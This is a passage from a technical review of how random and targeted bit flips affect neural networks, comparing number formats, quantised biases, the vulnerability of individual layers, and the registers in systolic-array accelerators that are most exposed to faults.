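| 32-bit fixed point, 21 integer bits | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
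| 16-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Moving the binary point reduced the failure rate of the three ImageNet networks by factors of about 80 to 270, but ConvNet's by a factor of only 1.4. Besides its few classes and layers, ConvNet's small values may help explain the difference. Normal values in its first three layers lie between about −2.2 and 1.7, so a format that reaches 32 still has spare range, and a flip in the top integer bit changes a value by 16. The same format has no spare range in AlexNet's early layers.

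Using fewer bits also lowered ConvNet's failure rate, which roughly halved from the 32-bit to the 16-bit float and between the two formats with five integer bits. Halving the number of latches would have this effect if each flip remained about as dangerous.

*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) describes using a format's spare range to protect the weights, by multiplying them by a constant before storing them and dividing them by it afterwards. In a fixed-point format, a flip still changes the stored number by the same amount, but the division then shrinks the error. Across four ImageNet networks, scaling raised accuracy under random flips by an average of about 42 percentage points in a format with two integer and five fraction bits. The gains in 32-bit and 16-bit floats were similar.

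### Shorter floats

For a floating-point number, the exponent sets the range. The familiar weight of 0.15625 shows how much the width of the exponent matters:

| Format | Exponent bits | Weight after a flip in the top exponent bit | Chance that a random flip hits that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 | $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ | 1 in 32 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ | 1 in 16 |
| 16-bit float | 5 | 10,240 | 1 in 16 |
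| 8-bit float, wide range | 5 | 10,240 | 1 in 8 |
| 8-bit float, narrow range | 4 | 40 | 1 in 8 |

A typical weight has one dangerous bit, whether it is stored as a 32-bit or a 16-bit float. If every bit is equally likely to flip, both formats have the same number of dangerous flips, but the flips do less harm in the 16-bit format. The difference matters most for small weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.0001 gives about 6.6 in a 16-bit float, which many networks could tolerate, and $3.4 \times 10^{34}$ in a 32-bit float.

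Measurements support this. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a flipped bit was much less likely to change the answer with 16-bit floats in NiN, and somewhat less likely in AlexNet. *Harden Deep Neural Networks* reports that 16-bit floats were also more resilient overall in its four networks when one weight bit in 1,000 flipped.

Bfloat16, a format common in machine learning, keeps all eight exponent bits of a 32-bit float but drops 16 of the fraction bits. *RangeGuard* (2026) calculates that even flipping every fraction bit changes a bfloat16 number by less than its own magnitude. As in other floats, the huge errors come from flips in the exponent, which takes up half of bfloat16's bits.

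Whether bfloat16 is worse than a 32-bit float depends on whether one compares them at the same number of flips or at the same fault rate per bit. A random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in bfloat16. But a network stored in bfloat16 has half as many bits, so at the same fault rate per bit it has the same number of top-exponent flips.

There is little direct evidence from convolutional networks. *MPGemmFI* (2023) describes flipping one, two or four bits in the products that a GPU computes for ResNet-18, and predicts the largest deviations in bfloat16 because so many of its bits are in the exponent. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested the formats in language models. Models using quantised integers recovered best from errors, followed by those using 16-bit floats, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The paper attributes bfloat16's result to its larger exponent. That can explain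 why it did worse than 16-bit floats, but not why it did worse than 32-bit floats, which have an equally wide exponent. Bfloat16 has a larger share of its bits in the exponent than either format, which explains both gaps.

The same study found that bit 14, the top exponent bit, was the one clearly dangerous bit in 16-bit floats. The model Phi answered yes-or-no questions with 62.79% accuracy after flips in that bit, and with between 80.46% and 92.89% accuracy after flips in other bits.

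Eight-bit floats are harder to judge because Bacellar and colleagues' comparison used fault rates too high to separate the formats. Their small convolutional networks did no better than guessing with 8-bit floats, and the same was true with 32-bit and 16-bit floats. The lowest fault rate in the comparison was one bit in 100, which flips the top exponent bit in 1% of all weights and leaves about 8% of 8-bit weights with at least one wrong bit.

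Posits are an alternative to ordinary floats that encode a number's rough scale in the length of a run of identical bits instead of a fixed exponent field. In a standard 32-bit posit, a single flip can change 0.15625 to a magnitude of at most 96. Numbers just below 1 can grow much more, because a flip can join two runs into a long one. For example, 0.9375 can become about 17 million. *An Investigation on Inherent Robustness of Posit Data Representation* (2021) compared 32-bit posits with 32-bit floats by exhaustive fault injection. The posit was less affected in more than 95% of the tests, and every machine-learning application in the study was more accurate with posits.

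### Eight-bit integers

A quantised network turns a stored integer $q$ into a real weight by the rule

$$w = S\,(q - Z)$$

where $S$ is the scale and $Z$ the zero point, an offset that many networks set to 0. Flipping bit $j$ of an 8-bit integer moves it by $2^j$ steps. The largest change comes from the sign bit, which moves it by 128 steps, or half its range.

What this means for the weight depends on the scale. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use the common method of giving each output channel its own scale:

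$$S = \frac{\max|w|}{127}$$

The worst flip in an integer weight changes it by about the magnitude of the largest weight in its channel. Deleting that largest weight would do nearly the same damage, so an integer flip is much closer to pruning than to a flip in a float's exponent.

With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.15625 rounds to 0.16 and is stored as the integer 16. Flipping bit 6 raises it to 0.80, and flipping the sign bit lowers it to −1.12. In the earlier two-logit example, class B wins only if this weight grows by more than 1, so none of the eight possible flips changes the predicted class.

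Integer flips also lack the two asymmetries of floats. Flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 change the number by the same amount, and the original value makes no difference. Bacellar and colleagues prove that if each bit of a $B$-bit integer flips with probability $p$, the expected squared error in the stored number is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3} + p^2(1+2q)^2$$

The second term is negligible for small $p$. With 8 bits, a scale of 0.01 and one flip per billion bits, the typical error in the weight is about 0.00005. The typical error was about $1.7 \times 10^{33}$ for the same weight in a 32-bit float.

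Hong and colleagues tested this on their LeNet with dropout and batch normalisation. Quantising it to 8 bits reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 49.0% to zero and lowered accuracy only from 99.24% to 99.03%. In a binarised version, where most weights are either −1 or 1, the vulnerable share was 1.0%. The paper's introduction gives the remaining share as 1–2%, which doesn't match these detailed results.

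In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared number formats under much heavier damage. They stored the weights of four ImageNet networks in a real 4 MB memory chip, hit it with an electromagnetic pulse, then read the weights back and ran the networks on a GPU. The pulse corrupted about 6% of the bits in 32-bit floats, 16-bit floats and 4-bit integers, and 7.5% in 8-bit integers. Networks with floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy. Those with integer weights did better overall, and the 8-bit VGG-11 kept a top-1 accuracy of around 70%, about what it had before the pulse.

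In the 32-bit networks, around 1.3% of the affected weights became NaN, and in one block of ResNet-18 the range of the weights grew from between −1.04 and 0.76 to about $\pm 3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Neither can happen with integers. But two features of the experiment also favoured the integer networks, and VGG-11 in particular. The chip holds only about 3% of an 8-bit VGG-11 at a time, so most of that network's weights were safe from any one pulse. The pulse also tended to fill memory with the bytes FE and FF (in hexadecimal), which are −2 and −1 in two's complement, so the affected weights became almost zero, as if pruned. Breier and colleagues instead describe these bytes as pushing an integer weight to its maximum.

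Quantisation does not protect a network from an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Breier and colleagues cite an attack by Rakin and colleagues in which about 13 well-chosen flips in integer weights reduced a network's accuracy to almost nothing. Random flips are very unlikely to hit such a combination.

### The few values that stay at 32 bits

An "8-bit" network usually keeps its biases at 32 bits. The chip adds them in the 32-bit accumulator, and rounding a bias to eight bits would shift every output in its channel by the same amount. The biases need little extra storage because each channel has only one. In LeNet, 236 of the 61,706 parameters are biases, and they take up 1.5% of the parameter bits if they use 32 bits each and the weights use eight.

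In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that most of the danger is in these few values. They flipped single random bits in six quantised convolutional networks and compared the 32-bit parameters with the 8-bit ones. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a flip in a 32-bit parameter reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in an 8-bit weight. The 32-bit flips also typically changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, while flips in 8-bit weights changed 1% by that much.

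The other networks showed the same pattern. The team averaged the squared change in the logits over 200 flips in each set of parameters. The average for a typical set of biases was between 65 and 12,000 times the average for a typical set of weights.

An example shows why biases are so sensitive. Suppose a layer's weights have a scale of 0.01 and its input activations a scale of 0.02. The accumulator's scale is the product of the two, 0.0002. The bias must use the same scale, so a bias of 0.5 is stored as 2,500. Suppose also that the layer's outputs have a scale of 0.02, so the largest possible output is $127 \times 0.02 = 2.54$.

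| Bit flipped in the bias | Added to every sum in the channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 210 |
| 30 | 214,748 |

(Bit 0 of 2,500 is 0, as are the others in the table, so each flip increases the bias.)

If the bias is a small positive number, flipping any of bits 16 to 30 adds at least 13 to it. This pushes practically every output in the channel to 2.54, at every position and for every image, so the channel no longer carries information about the image. If the bias is a small negative number, its upper bits are 1s in two's complement, and flipping any of bits 16 to 30 makes it a large negative number. ReLU then sets the whole channel to zero. Flipping the sign bit instead sets the channel to zero when the bias is positive and pushes its outputs to 2.54 when the bias is negative.

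The worst flip in one of the layer's weights changes that weight by 1.28. The output changes by 0.51 where the matching activation is 0.4, and doesn't change where the activation is zero. No activation scales down a change in the bias. Like the fixed-point numbers with 21 integer bits, the bias also has a lot of spare range, with about 15 bits whose values far exceed the normal range.

This also explains why range restriction failed. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger's limits to all six networks and repeated the same flips in the 32-bit parameters. In each network, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in exactly as many runs as before. The 8-bit format had already capped the huge sums at the largest output it could store, 2.54 in the example. Engineers set that maximum from the activations on sample images, and Ranger sets its limits in much the same way. The two sets of limits were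 identical in 91% of the activation layers, so a channel stuck at 2.54 is within Ranger's limits even though its values are wrong.

Stricter limits, set separately for each channel and applied after every operation, helped only ResNet50, whose accuracy fell to chance level in 66.5% of runs instead of 89.8%. The accuracy of the other five networks still fell to chance level in at least 96.8% of runs. Storing the weights in six or four bits doesn't remove the problem either, because the biases stay at 32 bits.

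Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in their 8-bit LeNet, which is consistent with these results. Their method turned the parameters in every layer, apparently including the biases, into integers from 0 to 255, so there were no 32-bit parameters to corrupt. Their result holds for 8-bit numbers, but most deployed 8-bit networks also contain numbers in other formats.

Quantisation still makes networks more resistant to random faults. In the six networks, 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, and 32-bit parameters hold the rest. In the network with the highest share of 8-bit weights, it would take about 500 random flips on average to hit a 32-bit parameter once. DS-CNN, a small speech-recognition network, has the lowest share, with 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit parameters. Random flips across all its parameters reduced its accuracy to chance in 33.4% of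 runs. The smallest networks, which are the most likely to run on cheap chips without memory protection, may therefore gain the least from quantisation.

The scale $S$ is another shared value, and many networks store it as a float. If its top exponent bit flips, every weight that uses it becomes enormous. Bacellar and colleagues point out that this is rare. If LeNet's largest layer has 48,000 8-bit weights, one 32-bit scale and one 8-bit zero point, a random flip in those bits has about a 1 in 9,600 chance of hitting the scale or zero point. Abumandour and colleagues cite experiments in which Gongye and Fei injected faults on a programmable chip and found that a single flip in a scale could make the whole network fail.

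### Binary and lookup-based networks

In a binary network, each weight is a single bit that stands for −1 or 1. Flipping it always changes the weight by 2, so there are no high-order bits that do far more damage than the rest. Hong and colleagues found only 623 vulnerable parameters in their binarised LeNet, which supports this. Of these, 150 were in the first convolutional layer, which has exactly 150 weights and which their method left in floating point. Another 420 were in the last layer. A change from −1 to 1 in a single weight seems too small to reduce accuracy by a tenth, so the last layer may have stayed in floating point too, as it often does in binary networks.

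*Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (Khoshavi, Sargolzaei et al., 2020) concludes the opposite, that using fewer bits makes a network more vulnerable. The experiments used two CIFAR-10 networks, one with 1-bit weights and activations and one with 2-bit weights and activations. The average loss of accuracy was negligible, but in the worst case the 1-bit network lost 19.25% after 100 faults, each of which corrupted a burst of eight bits.

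Both networks in their comparison received the same number of faults. The 1-bit network has about 1.6 million bits and the 2-bit network about 3.2 million, so at the same fault rate per bit the 2-bit network would have twice as many faults. A single fault plausibly matters more when each bit carries more of the information. But this comparison is only between one bit and two, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing from floats to integers, which removes the huge errors.

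A radiation test by Libano and colleagues, which Breier and colleagues cite, shows both effects. A small binary network on a programmable chip was about 39% less sensitive to radiation than the full-precision version, but the faults that did affect its output were about 12% more likely to cause a misclassification.

Bacellar and colleagues compared the formats over a wide range of fault rates, using fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Networks with 32-bit or 16-bit floats dropped to chance accuracy when about one bit in 100,000 flipped, while binary networks stayed usable up to about one in 1,000. The lowest fault rate in their tests of convolutional networks was one bit in 100. At that rate the floating-point versions were already at chance accuracy, and the binary version failed at slightly higher rates.

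They also tested networks that have no weights. Each neuron reads a few bits, uses them as an address and outputs the single bit stored there. A neuron with six inputs has a table of 64 bits, and a flip in one of them matters only when the inputs form that address, whereas a flipped weight can matter whenever its input isn't zero. These lookup-based networks lost about 2% of their accuracy with a tenth of their bits flipped, and 8% with a fifth flipped. The tasks were small, such as recognising digits and spoken keywords, and nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network.

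## Which layers are most vulnerable

The number format limits the size of an error, but the same error can do more harm in one layer than in another. Published rankings of the layers contradict each other, even for networks with the same name. Li and colleagues flipped single bits in the arithmetic latches while AlexNet ran with 16-bit floats. Faults in the first two layers very rarely changed the answer, while faults in the three fully connected layers at the end changed it more often. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) corrupted about 1% of the numbers in one layer at a time and found AlexNet's second and first convolutional layers the most sensitive.

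Two other groups tested number formats with very few bits. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) ran three tiny classifiers of satellite images on a microcontroller. They flipped random weight bits in one layer until the prediction for any image changed, then restored the weights and started again. In *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators*, Khoshavi, Broyles and Bi (2020) injected up to 100 faults at a time into a binary network running on a programmable chip.

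| Study | Network | Fault | Damage measured | Worst layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | AlexNet, CaffeNet | One flip in a latch, 16-bit float | Changed top class | Fully connected layers at the end |
| Li | NiN | Same | Same | All about equal |
| Beyer | VGG16, VGG19 | One flip in a layer's output | Changed predictions | First pooling layers, early convolutions |
| Beyer | 12-layer traffic-sign network | Same | Same | Last layer |
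| Bires | ResNet8 | One flip in an activation, 32-bit float | Changed top class | First three layers |
| Debnath | AlexNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet18 | 1% of a layer's numbers, 16-bit fixed point | Lost accuracy | Early convolutions |
| Debnath | VGG16 | Same | Same | Last layer |
| Debnath | MobileNetV2 | Same | Same | Spread through the network |
| Guimarães | Three networks of 2 to 4 layers | Accumulating flips, 4-bit and 8-bit weights | Any changed prediction | First layer |
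| Khoshavi | Binary network | Up to 100 faults | Lost accuracy | First layer |

Half of the rows list the early layers as the most vulnerable, but the studies measure vulnerability differently. Some flip one bit in each layer, while others flip thousands of times as many bits in a large layer as in a small one.

### Two versions of AlexNet

Local response normalisation protects the first two layers of the AlexNet that Li and colleagues tested. The AlexNet that Debnath and colleagues tested probably lacks it. They list 61.10 million parameters, which matches the PyTorch library's version without normalisation, whereas the original design has about 60.97 million. If they used the PyTorch version, its early layers lacked the protection that made them the safest in the other study. The two studies also differ in number format, fault location and number of flips, so the missing normalisation can't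 fully explain their different results.

Debnath and colleagues averaged the loss of accuracy over seven fault patterns and over faults in weights and in activations, with 50 trials for each layer and pattern:

| Network | Accuracy without faults | Most sensitive layers, with average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.1% | Second convolution 57.9, first convolution 36.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 67.4% | First convolution 31.5, next module 24.1 and 19.0 |
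| ResNet18 | 85.2% | First convolution 39.3, first residual blocks 15.9 and 12.7 |
| VGG16 | 87.9% | Last fully connected layer 18.3, second convolution 15.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | 1-by-1 convolutions in blocks 2, 7 and 14: 20.4, 18.4 and 17.6 |

One of the seven patterns flips only the lowest four bits, which had almost no effect when tested on whole networks. AlexNet could therefore lose at most about 66 points on this average, and faults in its second convolutional layer caused nearly that large a loss.

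These scores don't measure the risk from a single bit flip, because each trial corrupted more values in layers that had more of them. Each weight trial corrupted about 41,000 of the 4.1 million weights in VGG16's last layer, but only about 370 in the second convolution. The order reverses for activations, because the second convolution produces 3.2 million and the last layer only 1,000. Averaging the weight and activation trials makes it impossible to tell which kind made a layer look sensitive.

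### Reach and damage

An error can disturb many numbers without changing the answer. Li and colleagues measured both effects in AlexNet. The share of faults that reached the last layer varied widely between the convolutional layers:

| Layer of the fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that reached the last layer | 19.38% | 6.20% | 8.28% | 6.08% | 1.63% |

Faults in the first layer had by far the greatest reach because they could spread through more layers, but they were among the least likely to change the answer. Only 1.63% of faults in the fifth layer got through, so at most that share could have changed the answer, and nearly all the disturbances that arrived from the first layer must have been harmless. Normalisation had made them small before they spread.

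Li and colleagues also attribute the higher risk in later layers to the narrower range of their normal values. Values in AlexNet's first layer run from about −692 to 663, and those in its last layer from −5.5 to 15.8. An error of 1,000 is about one and a half times the largest normal value in the first layer and 63 times the largest in the last. But NiN's range also narrows, from a maximum of 1,389 in the third layer to 88 in the twelfth, and its layers were about equally vulnerable. A narrow range probably matters less than the lack of later normalisation or pooling to remove the error. The fully connected layers are also close to the logits, and every output of one feeds every output of the next.

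The number of activations a flipped bit disturbs predicts damage better across very different kinds of fault than among similar ones. In the quantised ResNet18 that Abumandour and colleagues tested, flips in the 32-bit parameters disturbed many more activations than flips in the 8-bit weights and did far more damage. Among the 8-bit weights alone, the few damaging flips were not reliably the ones that disturbed the most activations. Counting disturbed activations can therefore find a bias that corrupts a whole channel, but it is a poor way to rank ordinary weights.

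### Weights and activations rank layers differently

The formulas that Huang and colleagues use to compare weight and activation errors can also rank the layers. For a layer with $C_{in}$ input channels, $C_{out}$ output channels, filters of width $K$ and feature maps of width $H$, a flip in a weight and a flip in an activation cause average errors of

$$E_w = \frac{\sigma}{K\sqrt{C_{in}C_{out}}} \qquad E_a = \frac{\sigma}{H\sqrt{C_{in}}}$$

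where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the change to the flipped number. The number of channels largely determines the risk from weights, while the size of the feature map matters for activations. Applied to VGG16, with the last convolution set to 1 in each column and $\sigma$ the same everywhere, the formulas give:

| Convolution | Error from a weight flip | Error from an activation flip |
|---|---|---|
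| First | 37 | 0.8 |
| Second | 8 | 0.2 |
| Sixth | 2 | 0.4 |
| Thirteenth (last) | 1 | 1 |

A flipped weight should do the most harm in the first layer, which has few weights, each influencing a large share of the output. For flipped activations, the most vulnerable layer should be the last convolution, where the feature maps are small.

The picture changes if every bit in the network is equally likely to flip. Large layers then receive more flips. Huang and colleagues combine independent errors by adding their squares, and a layer has $K^2C_{in}C_{out}$ weights, so its total squared error is proportional to

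$$K^2C_{in}C_{out} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{K^2C_{in}C_{out}} = \sigma^2$$

Layer size cancels out for both weights and activations. By this reasoning, a weight in a small layer is riskier than a weight in a large one, but all layers contribute equally to the total risk.

Experiments that corrupt the same fraction of every layer can test this, and they show that some layers are more vulnerable than others. Debnath and colleagues found such differences, as did Rahaman and colleagues, who flipped bits at the same low rate in one layer at a time of quantised networks. In every network Rahaman and colleagues studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile and the large late layers were robust. The differences must come from what the formulas leave out, such as the distribution of values, ReLU, pooling and normalisation.

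Results for activation faults in VGG16 contradict the formulas more directly. Beyer and colleagues found that the convolutional layers generally became less critical from one block to the next, whereas the formulas predict more harm in the last convolution than in the first. They suggest that the deeper layers matter less because the network has already extracted the essential features. The floating-point format could also explain the trend, because a large activation has several bits that make it far larger when flipped. In an activation of 100, one random flip in eight multiplies the value by 256 or more. If VGG16's early activations are larger than its late ones, or less often zero, a random flip in an early layer will produce a huge value more often.

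In their small traffic-sign network, by contrast, the last layer was the most critical. It outputs 43 probabilities, one per class. Flipping the top exponent bit of any of the 42 lower probabilities makes its class the prediction, and one random flip in 33 does this. No later layer can correct the error. An early layer can exceed this rate only if its activations each have several bits that cause large errors when flipped and most of those errors change the classification, which may be true in VGG but not in the smaller network.

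Khoshavi and colleagues' binary network was also far more sensitive to faults in activations than in weights. A hundred single-bit faults in the activations reduced its accuracy from 80.5% to about 75.2% on average, while the same number in the weights made almost no difference. The first layer was by far the most vulnerable. The network doesn't binarise its input, so a flip there can change a number by more than one step, unlike in later layers. If every layer received the same number of faults, a small first layer would also have had a larger fraction of its bits corrupted.

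### The number format can hide the differences

The layers probably differ less in vulnerability when weights are stored as 32-bit floats. Hong and colleagues found that 47.34% of the sampled parameters in AlexNet were vulnerable. The fully connected layers hold 96% of AlexNet's parameters, so about 45% to 49% of the parameters in those layers must be vulnerable, whatever the share in the convolutional layers. In ResNet50, where nearly all the parameters are in convolutional layers, 47.82% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable.

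Both figures are close to half, which suggests that a weight's sign matters more than its layer. An error of $10^{37}$ is too large for a wide range of normal values or a few extra layers to absorb. A layer's position matters more for 8-bit weights, whose errors are similar in size to the network's normal values. First and last layers can still differ from the rest, as they did in LeNet, where negative weights were vulnerable too.

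### Risk per flip and total risk

Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, and a flip in any of them has a 2% chance of changing the answer. Another layer has 1,000,000 weights, and a flip in any of them has a 0.2% chance. If every weight flips once, the first layer causes 20 failures on average and the second causes 2,000. The second layer causes 100 times as many failures even though a flip in one of its weights is only a tenth as likely to change the answer.

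An engineer who can protect only 1,000 weights should choose the first layer, although this would remove just 1% of the failures. Studies that report the risk per flip show where protection is most efficient, but a layer's share of all failures also depends on how many flips occur in it.

Exposure also depends on where faults occur. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory and that faults strike the arithmetic. They calculate the vulnerability of each feature map as

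$$V = P_{\text{origin}} \times P_{\text{propagation}}$$

The first factor is the chance that a fault occurs in that feature map, taken to be the map's share of the network's multiply-adds. The second is the chance that the resulting error makes the network misclassify the image.

The vulnerability of each layer in AlexNet depends on how many faults it receives and how harmful each one is. The fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights but do only about 8% of the 724 million multiply-adds. Li and colleagues found arithmetic faults more harmful there than in the early layers, but if each multiply-add is equally likely to suffer a fault, about 92% of the faults occur in the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers would then cause most of the failures only if a fault in them were more than 11 times as likely to change the answer as an average fault in a convolutional layer. When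 the faults are in stored weights, the fully connected layers receive nearly all the flips.

The same distinction affects a result from Guimarães and colleagues, who stored 4-bit weights either two to a byte or one to a byte with the other four bits unused. The packed networks failed after fewer flips, and they concluded that packing makes a network less reliable. But the unpacked weights occupy twice as much memory, so at the same fault rate per bit they receive twice as many flips. If half of these flips land in the unused bits and have no effect, the two layouts should produce wrong predictions about equally often.

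The bit-level results are also odd. Low-order bits caused most of the wrong predictions, while flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights usually crashed the program, which a wrong weight alone shouldn't do. The low-order result may partly reflect the strict test, which counted a failure as soon as one image changed class, even if the network had originally classified that image by a narrow margin.

### Differences within a layer

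Ranking whole layers hides large differences between the feature maps within them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on average, 30% of a network's feature maps accounted for 76% of the output corruptions. The average feature map in that 30% therefore caused about seven times as many corruptions as the average one outside it. Some of this difference arises because feature maps that need more multiply-adds receive more faults.

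The team ranked feature maps because single neurons give unstable results. If an object moves to another part of the image, different neurons respond to it, but the same filter still detects it. The ranking also changed little when the team tried other kinds of error. They propose computing the most vulnerable feature maps twice and comparing the copies. This made SqueezeNet ten times as resilient with 30% more computation.

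Individual weights also differ in vulnerability. Rahaman and colleagues scored every weight in a quantised ResNet-18 by the damage an attacker could do with it. The top 1% of weights were in layers that hold 24.8% of the network's weights. Protecting all of those layers therefore covers about 25 weights for every one in the top 1%, so even a correct ranking of layers is an imprecise guide to which weights are most vulnerable.

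With those layers protected, the network kept 95.0% accuracy when 6% of the bits were wrong. Extending protection to the layers containing the next 8% of weights roughly doubled the overhead and brought no improvement. However, errors in the test occurred only in the memory holding the protected layers, so the result shows that the error-correcting code works there, but not that the other three quarters of the weights could tolerate the same error rate.

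### Predicting the sensitive parts

The direct way to find vulnerable layers is to inject faults into one layer at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. Testing every combination of layers to find the best group to protect takes much longer. Huang and colleagues calculate that choosing five layers out of 153 this way would take about 420 years at 20 seconds per test.

The paper's statistical model avoids testing every combination of layers. If errors from different layers are independent, the squared error from a group of layers is the sum of their individual squared errors, so the worst group of three is the three layers with the largest individual errors. For VGG-11, this means testing eight convolutional layers with 1,000 images each instead of 56 combinations with 10,000 images each, which is 70 times fewer runs. Injecting only flips in the top bit and scaling the result saves more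 time, and the paper reports a 560-fold saving in total.

Mahmoud and colleagues speed up injection by using more information from each run. Most faults leave the predicted class unchanged, so a simple count of wrong answers needs many injections to separate two feature maps. They measure the change in cross-entropy loss instead, a score that increases as the network gives the correct class a lower probability:

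$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |L_{\text{fault-free}} - L_i|$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss after the $i$-th of $N$ injections. A fault now counts even if the prediction stays correct, for example when it lowers the probability of the right class from 90% to 60%. The resulting ranking was comparable to one based on misclassifications, and for ResNet50 it took a tenth of the time.

They also tried six scores that need no injections. Some use the largest activation in a feature map, the range of its activations or their average size. Others use gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when a number changes slightly. These scores are even faster but less accurate.

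*HASHTAG* (2021) describes a gradient method for finding the layers most vulnerable to attacks on their weights. The method uses a Taylor expansion, which uses the slope of the loss to estimate the effect of changing a weight. In its simplest form, if a weight $w$ has gradient $g$ and a flip changes it by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by about $g\,\Delta w$. Rahaman and colleagues used a related score to find the layers that attackers target in language models. Their score sums $|g\,w|$ over a layer's weights, and each term estimates the effect of deleting one weight.

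Such an estimate is reasonable for small changes. A flip in an 8-bit weight may be small enough, but a top-exponent flip in a 32-bit float isn't, because the slope at 0.15625 is almost useless for predicting the loss at $5 \times 10^{37}$. Gradients can also fail to show the vulnerability of a neuron that ReLU has set to zero, because its gradient is zero for that image even though a large enough positive error would turn it on.

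Khoshavi and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of values is, to estimate how likely each layer of a binary network was to tolerate faults. Their estimates also put the first layers among the most sensitive. This agrees with the injection results for binary networks, but the two studies used the same network designs, so the agreement adds little evidence about other networks. Searches for the most damaging flips give less consistent results. The attack in *DeepHammer* (2020) mostly targeted early layers in VGG and AlexNet, but both early and late layers in ResNets.

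### What holds across networks

One flip in a low-precision weight tends to do more harm in a small early convolution than in a large late layer. This is the most consistent pattern, and experiments on several kinds of network support it. One reason, based on the formulas, is that each weight in a small layer has more influence on that layer's output. Protecting these layers also adds little overhead because they contain few weights. In AlexNet, the first convolution has about 23,000 of the 61 million weights.

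There is no comparable rule for activation and arithmetic faults. Early layers were the most vulnerable in ResNet8 and VGG, while late layers were the most vulnerable in Li and colleagues' AlexNet. The final layer needs separate attention in any classifier because no later layer can mask its errors, though it usually accounts for a small part of the arithmetic. For the other layers, a vulnerability ranking is reliable only for the network, number format and type of fault tested. Finding where most failures will start also requires multiplying each layer's vulnerability by its exposure to faults.

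## Which circuits inside the chip are most vulnerable

Most accelerators compute one layer after another on the same circuits, so a list of vulnerable layers doesn't tell an engineer which parts of the chip to protect. Injecting faults in software helps only to a limited extent, because the researcher has to choose which numbers a fault corrupts. In a real chip, which numbers are corrupted depends on the wiring and the timing.

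Register-level simulation models the chip as a set of registers, each holding a few bits, and the logic that updates them in every clock cycle. Researchers flip one bit in a specific register during a specific cycle, and the simulation calculates which of the network's values change and by how much.

### Inside a systolic array

Many of these simulations model a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data only to their neighbours. Google's Tensor Processing Unit has one with 256 rows and 256 columns. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulated much smaller 8-bit arrays, starting with two rows and two columns.

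Each unit first loads one 8-bit weight and keeps it. The 8-bit activations enter from the left and move one unit to the right each cycle. A unit multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the product to the 32-bit partial sum from the unit above, and passes the new sum down. At the bottom of each column, a 32-bit accumulator collects the results.

The array is usually too small to process a whole layer at once. Each output in LeNet's second convolutional layer is a sum of 150 products, and an array with two rows adds only two of them per pass, so the accumulator adds 75 partial sums and the bias. The chip then drops the lowest bits of the total, rounds it and clips it to 8 bits. A lookup table applies ReLU, and a pooling circuit keeps the largest value in each block.

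Jonckers and colleagues flipped one random bit in a random cycle and compared the result with a fault-free run. The accumulators were the most vulnerable registers:

| Network | Images | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance that a flip changed the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | MNIST | 96.9% | 25% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 30% |

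The 32-bit partial-sum registers inside the array were the next most vulnerable. Flips in the 8-bit registers, which hold weights, activations and the outputs of the later steps, rarely changed the predicted class.

### Why accumulators are vulnerable

An accumulator has a much wider range than the 8-bit output it produces. In the earlier example of a quantised layer, one unit in the accumulator was worth 0.0002 and the largest possible output was 2.54. Each of the accumulator's top 18 bits is worth more than this maximum, so a flip in any of them usually pushes the output to one end of its range. Flips in the 32-bit biases of quantised networks are dangerous for the same reason.

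Accumulators also hold their values for longer. A unit in the array passes on its partial sum after one cycle, but an accumulator keeps a running total through every pass, so an error at any point stays in the total.

The pooling registers help to separate these two effects because they also hold values for a long time but are only 8 bits wide. When LeNet classified MNIST images on the smallest array, almost 18% of flips in these registers changed the logits because the values were in use for so long. Almost none changed the class, because the narrow 8-bit range kept the errors small.

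*On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal, 2018) found the same ranking in a different design, a fully connected network with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. Registers for intermediate sums were the most vulnerable, followed by those for weights and then those for inputs. The sums needed the most integer bits, and an error in a sum goes straight into the next addition. An error in a weight is first multiplied by an input, which usually shrinks it, because 84.5% of the inputs were between 0 and 0.1.

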